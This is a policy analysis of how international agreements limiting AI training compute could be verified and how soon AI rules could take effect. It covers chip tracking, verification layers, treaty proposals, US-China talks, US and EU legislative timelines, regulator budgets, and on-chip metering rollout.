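Even a perfect re-run doesn't show what the other chips in the building were doing, so inspectors have to compare all declared work with the site's capacity. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A 5% error in the inspectors' estimate of that total could cause them to overlook 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold.

### Finding what nobody declared

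Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Most detailed view of the work | A state may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
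| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews with staff | Has precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Needs no permission | Hard for others to check |

The layers that rely on people are the only ones a treaty could use soon. They might work well against a large project. If 500 people knew about a secret data centre and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. With 50 people it would be about 40%. A government that chose loyal staff and threatened their families could greatly reduce these chances.

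Counting chips offers a firmer limit. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so treaty partners could track chips from the factory. But the count has to be very accurate. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and if inspectors lost track of 2% of them, the missing 400,000 could complete four training runs of 10^26 FLOP every 29 days. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips in China alone is 660,000. If a treaty were signed today, at least one side would therefore not know where a large number of existing chips were. Inspectors would have to spend years searching for those chips, or waiting for them to wear out, before the count was reliable.

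### What nuclear inspection teaches

AI researchers often cite nuclear inspection as a model, but *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) points out that they tend to confuse two different systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, and tries to detect in time whether a country has diverted enough material for a weapon. Arms control treaties instead let rival states check each other's weapons. These checks can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests.

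An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would risk missing secret ones, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. Until 1991 the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret enrichment programme elsewhere. The agency later gained wider powers in many countries, including access to more sites and the right to take environmental samples.

Chips are easier to track than uranium in some ways, because they have serial numbers, come from a few factories and go out of date within years. But their use is harder to check. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, and stray particles can reveal enrichment long after it took place. A chip can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day, and once someone deletes the records, no trace of the training remains.

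The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays fixed, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall sixfold a year. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb. And a finished AI model can be copied, so inspectors who find a violation late cannot simply lock the model away.

Daley argues that the problems of verification make each other worse. Better monitoring reveals more secrets, so states want to restrict it. The restrictions leave doubts, which give opponents at home a reason to demand more monitoring. Panda adds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Both points suggest that better sensors alone won't produce a treaty, although governments are unlikely to sign one they can't check at all.

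### The treaty proposals compared

The strictest detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those from 10^22 FLOP. Countries would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it under monitoring. Existing AI services could continue. The 10^24 FLOP limit is a hundredth of the American states' threshold, but about three times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

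Daley analyses a much weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but neither would have to stop. Ansari summarises proposals for broader systems from Haydn Belfield and from a group led by Ramiah. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for new technology.

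| Proposal | Limit | Institution | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Coalition with its own technical body | Monitoring of registered clusters, and inspections of suspected sites |
| Daley's example | Declaration above an agreed amount, no ban | Joint technical secretariat | Records of chip use, with access to a site if evidence suggests a breach |
| Belfield | National rules based on compute | Agency modelled on the IAEA, and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chip tracking and international verification |
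| Ramiah and colleagues | Caps on FLOP | A global "pause button" | Chip registries and licences that expire |
| Choussat and Khoja | An agreed slowdown | Auditors | Broad access to companies |

Daley's version is the easiest to accept, because a country loses little by announcing what it already planned to do. It also achieves the least, since both sides could keep building more dangerous systems as long as they declared them. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose would achieve much more if both sides complied, but each would risk far more if the other cheated, so it requires much better verification.

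The auditors in Choussat and Khoja's plan could start soonest, and they could see research that doesn't show up in compute totals. But the plan relies on two rivals letting outsiders examine their most valuable technology. It would also miss a secret government project outside the companies, so it still needs a way to find hidden chips.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could avoid building one conspicuous data centre by training a model across many small ones. If it divided 100,000 H100s among 100 sites, each site would draw about 1.6 megawatts, and satellites would be unlikely to identify them. Training methods that exchange updates less often make this possible, but so far only for models much smaller than frontier models.

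Scattered chips still appear in a registry, and location checks work equally well on them. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect a training run split across cloud providers as long as each provider can recognise training on its own machines. The new classification results make that more plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a provider's many customers might all be working for one organisation.

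Closing the gap takes a limit as low as the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose. An unregistered cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Doing it in one year would take five such clusters working together, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 500, if they lost no efficiency. A treaty that registered only sites with 10,000 chips or more would be far easier to evade, but the lower limit would require inspectors to deal with universities, hospitals and small companies.

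### Models that need less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, such as Plan A, a proposal to make advances in algorithms public. Plan A's supporters assumed that monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit those advances. If less compute is enough, small unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner, and another commenter concludes that a pause could not last as long.

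Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that this year's better methods reduce the requirement about threefold. Matching that model would then take about 10^26 FLOP, or 8,000 H100s running for a year. A good chip registry could detect a diversion of that size.

The reply only delays the problem. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years. Ten servers holding 80 H100s could do that in a year, and no inspection system could reliably find ten hidden servers. This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. But a researcher can develop a better algorithm with modest computing power, and inspectors would have to rely mainly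 on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to detect such work. Compute verification can therefore support a pause of a few years, but a longer one would depend on controlling research, which is much harder to check and much more intrusive.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China discussed AI safety several times in 2026 but have announced nothing that requires inspections. After a summit in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI. The United States had made no matching statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls.

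President Xi visited Washington a few days later and called for AI safeguards while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both governments then announced a regular AI dialogue, with a session in November, and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

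The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would be extremely difficult to verify, because an outside inspector could not tell whether a person had really made a decision or only pressed a button.

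A channel for reporting AI incidents needs no inspectors, since a country that has lost control of an AI system may have its own reasons to warn others. Limits on training are harder to agree on because one country is ahead. Daley notes that the leading country has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a lasting advantage. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal. American chip controls could thus provide bargaining power, but only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for concessions.

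Joint technical work could start before any such bargain. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and a treaty limiting the size of tests came into force two years later. Panda proposes an exchange of verification experts for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also recommend research that both countries can trust, and say the available methods need more testing. For example, the two sides could use a small shared cluster to try to re-run part of a harmless model's training, and to try to cheat without the other noticing.

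## How soon each kind of rule could take effect

California's S.B. 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. A chip function that engineers began designing today might not be common until the 2030s. Most other measures would fall between these two. A reporting rule needs a law and a few officials to read the reports. Licensing also needs people who can test models and a standard to test them against. New chip functions need years of engineering before the first sale.

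### Dates in current laws and bills

The calendar below assumes that the president signs the defence bill in late December 2026, and that the bill contains the Chip Security Act with the deadlines from its March version. It also assumes, more speculatively, that the SAFE AI Act becomes law in mid-2027.

| Date | What takes effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Outside auditors at six AI companies | Voluntary accord |
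| 1 January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's reporting duties | Law |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Law |
| End of 2027 | Location checks, or an equivalent, on exported chips | Bill |
| 2028 | Illinois's yearly audits and published frameworks | Law |
| End of 2028 | Government assessment of stronger chip security | Bill |
| End of 2028 | Most duties in the SAFE AI Act | Draft |
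| End of 2030 | Last date for requiring the stronger chip security | Bill |

The later stages of the Chip Security Act are much less certain than the first. As Rehman explains, the Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger security mechanisms and up to two more to require them. The March 2026 version lets the department decide whether to impose the requirement ("may"), whereas the May 2025 version obliged it to do so ("shall") and allowed one year for the assessment. Within the first year the department would also have to write a rule on reporting chips whose location nobody can confirm, including any that show signs of tampering. These periods are all maximums, so officials could act sooner.

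Governments can also postpone a law's deadlines if the work those deadlines depend on isn't finished. The EU delayed its requirements for high-risk AI systems largely because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. A licensing law could be delayed for a similar reason, since there is still no agreed way to test a frontier model.

Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate used earlier, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train when the president signs the Act would take only about 7 × 10^24 by the time most of the duties begin.

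However, the regulator could use the 18 months to hire people. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a check before release is only as strong as the capacity of the agency that carries it out. It therefore makes sense to start each duty only when somebody can enforce it. The draft partly does this, since the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Laws can also expire too early. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have ended its transparency and audit duties three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Three years is long enough to try out a reporting form, but a chip maker that needs four years to develop a function has little reason to start if the law that calls for it may expire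 first.

### Staff and budgets

The American testing centre, CAISI, is poorly prepared for a larger job. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has $10 million a year, less than the $15 million that Third Way reported. It has stopped publishing its research. In April its new director lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is filling in.

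Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

A House committee approved a bill in June that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would have to provide the money separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

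A rough calculation supports the higher figure. If a team of ten people needs 45 days to test a model, it can test about eight models a year. At $400,000 per person, including overheads, each team would cost $4 million a year. Testing the 24 models that Kumar and Manning expected above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 would take three teams and $12 million. Testing the 81 they expected by the end of 2028 would take ten teams and $40 million, not counting repeat tests or computing. Their forecast may be too high, but $20 million a year would cover only about 40 models.

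The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American centre. But Ansari notes that the institute tests models before release only by agreement with their developers, so it could lose access if a company stopped cooperating. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but only 36 people to evaluate models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $191 million in 2025, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. The ping servers for location checks would take up only a small part of that, but investigators would be scarcer. If repeated pings cleared 95% of the 20,000 silent chips in the earlier example, 1,000 would remain. BIS would need 20 investigators to resolve those cases in a year if each could handle 50. It would have to find those investigators while its staff also enforced the November rule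 on remote access and reviewed sales of H200s to China one by one.

### How long new chip functions would take

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If the companies started in January 2027, the first chips with metering would go on sale between July 2028 and January 2031, and metering would become widespread enough between July 2032 and January 2035.

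The second part of that estimate looks cautious, because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast that new ones soon outnumber the old. If total computing power multiplies by *g* each year and no chips retire, the share held by chips sold since the rule began is:

share after *t* years = 1 − 1 ÷ *g*^*t*

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents when the rule starts and the total triples each year. A year later it has 60 million, of which 40 million, or 67%, are new. After two years, new chips account for 160 million of 180 million, or 89%. Epoch AI estimates that the actual total has grown slightly faster since 2022, doubling about every seven months, or increasing about 3.3-fold a year.

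| Yearly growth in total compute | New chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (measured) | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| Threefold | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| Twofold | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 80% |

Growth at the measured rate can't last long. If the present total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents tripled every year until January 2031, it would reach 1.6 billion. Even if the chips were as efficient as Nvidia's B200, they would draw around 1,300 gigawatts, more than a third of the electricity the world now generates. The lower rows of the table are therefore a better guide to the early 2030s, when the first chips would reach the market under the slower development estimates. In that case, four years is a reasonable guess for how long the function would take to spread.

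Retiring old chips would raise the share of computing power that has the function, but sales by companies the rule doesn't cover would lower it. If companies that left the function out supplied a tenth of new computing power, chips with it would provide 80% of the total after two years of threefold annual growth, instead of 89%.

These percentages matter most to a regulator that wants to see the largest training runs, because developers do those on their newest chips. They are less reassuring if the regulator wants to keep a particular ability out of reach, because old chips keep working. 8,000 H100s, or one in 2,500 of a stock of 20 million, can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. Delay also adds to the old stock, so if total computing power kept tripling each year, starting in January 2031 instead of July 2028 would leave about 16 times as much computing power without the function.

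### The spread of chipmaking

Chip functions depend on governments being able to tell the few companies that design and make AI chips what to build. Ansari warns that this leverage may weaken in about the time it takes to develop the functions. As of 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors.

Experts disagree about how quickly China will join them. The studies Ansari reviews range from one that puts Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in areas such as EUV lithography to one that finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both can be right, because a country can make a competitive chip on older equipment if it accepts higher costs and lower output. Low, Turner and Dean forecast commercial Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s, which is when China could produce advanced chips cheaply in large numbers, although it had usable AI chips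 well before 2026.

On that forecast, chip functions would arrive a few years before the Chinese machines, even in the slow case of January 2035. There would be time to build the functions into the chips that most of the world buys, if work started soon. But they would not reach Chinese-made chips already in use, and would reach later ones only if Beijing ordered its manufacturers to include them. It is therefore largely too late for an agreement with China to rely on a design imposed by Western suppliers.

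Strict export controls might shorten the period further. Ansari cites a theoretical model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones encourage evasion. The model doesn't show where American policy falls between the two.

The growing number of chip designers complicates regulation more than new factories in friendly countries do. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and the Japanese company Rapidus plans to start mass production in 2027. These factories will give more governments a say, but regulators would still deal with a handful of manufacturers. With more designers, a rule written around Nvidia's products would miss the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and each company would need its own version of any new chip function.

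### Reporting and audits, 2027 to 2030

Much of this regime will take effect without any further decision. By August 2027, three states and the EU will have their main reporting requirements in force, and Illinois will add an audit requirement in 2028. The voluntary accord should help with those audits, because the auditors hired by the six companies this month will have had a year's practice before the Illinois requirement begins.

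The main threat is a federal law that replaces state laws with weaker rules. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would have overridden state laws, but the three latest proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable shift. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe federal rules as a minimum, and one of them, the Republican Celeste Maloy, wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

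Without more staff, the EU's AI Office would probably closely examine a few of the models above its threshold and accept the other providers' documents largely without checking them.

### Licensing, 2027 to 2030

Informal licensing could resume within days, as the government showed in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic. A licensing law will take much longer. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so Schiff and Trahan will have to reintroduce theirs. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft.

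Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which would improve the prospects for such a law. But President Trump can veto it until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call. But Trump has since signed the accord on audits, and some Republicans want to go further. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, wants a law that ensures the administration's informal testing continues.

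If Trump signed a licensing law in mid-2027 that took effect after 18 months, licensing could begin at the end of 2028. If supporters had to wait for the next president and won a vote by mid-2029, licensing would begin at the end of 2030. In either case, the testing centre would need a much larger budget well before the first application arrived.

Congress can introduce a bill quickly, but passing one is harder. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Chip Security Act has taken more than a year and a half to come close to passing. A disaster could speed things up, as it did in June 1938, when Congress made drug approval mandatory less than a year after the sulfanilamide poisonings came to light. Legislators who write a law that fast tend to use whatever draft is available, so the details of the current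 bills matter even if none of them passes soon.

### Licensing backed by hardware checks, 2027 to 2030

Under this regime, the government would use evidence from hardware to find unlicensed training runs. An early version could work by about 2029 with little new technology. It would combine licence checks and chip-hour reports by cloud providers, similar records from companies that own their chips, and checks on the location of chips abroad.

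Besides a licensing law, this would require a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 and had not finished it a year later, so two years is a prudent estimate. Congress would also have to go beyond the Chip Security Act, which covers only chips that are exported or already abroad, because the leading American developers do much of their training in the United States.

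A stronger version, with metering or expiring licences in the chip itself, is possible by 2030 only if development goes well. Chips that went on sale in July 2028 could provide 89% of the world's computing power by July 2030 if the total kept tripling every year and every maker took part. At the slow end of the estimate, the first chips would not appear until January 2031. Companies would have to start work in 2027, before they knew whether a licensing law would pass, so the government would probably have to pay for some of the work or promise to buy the chips. If companies waited for licensing to begin at the end of 2028, even the fastest development would not finish until mid-2030.
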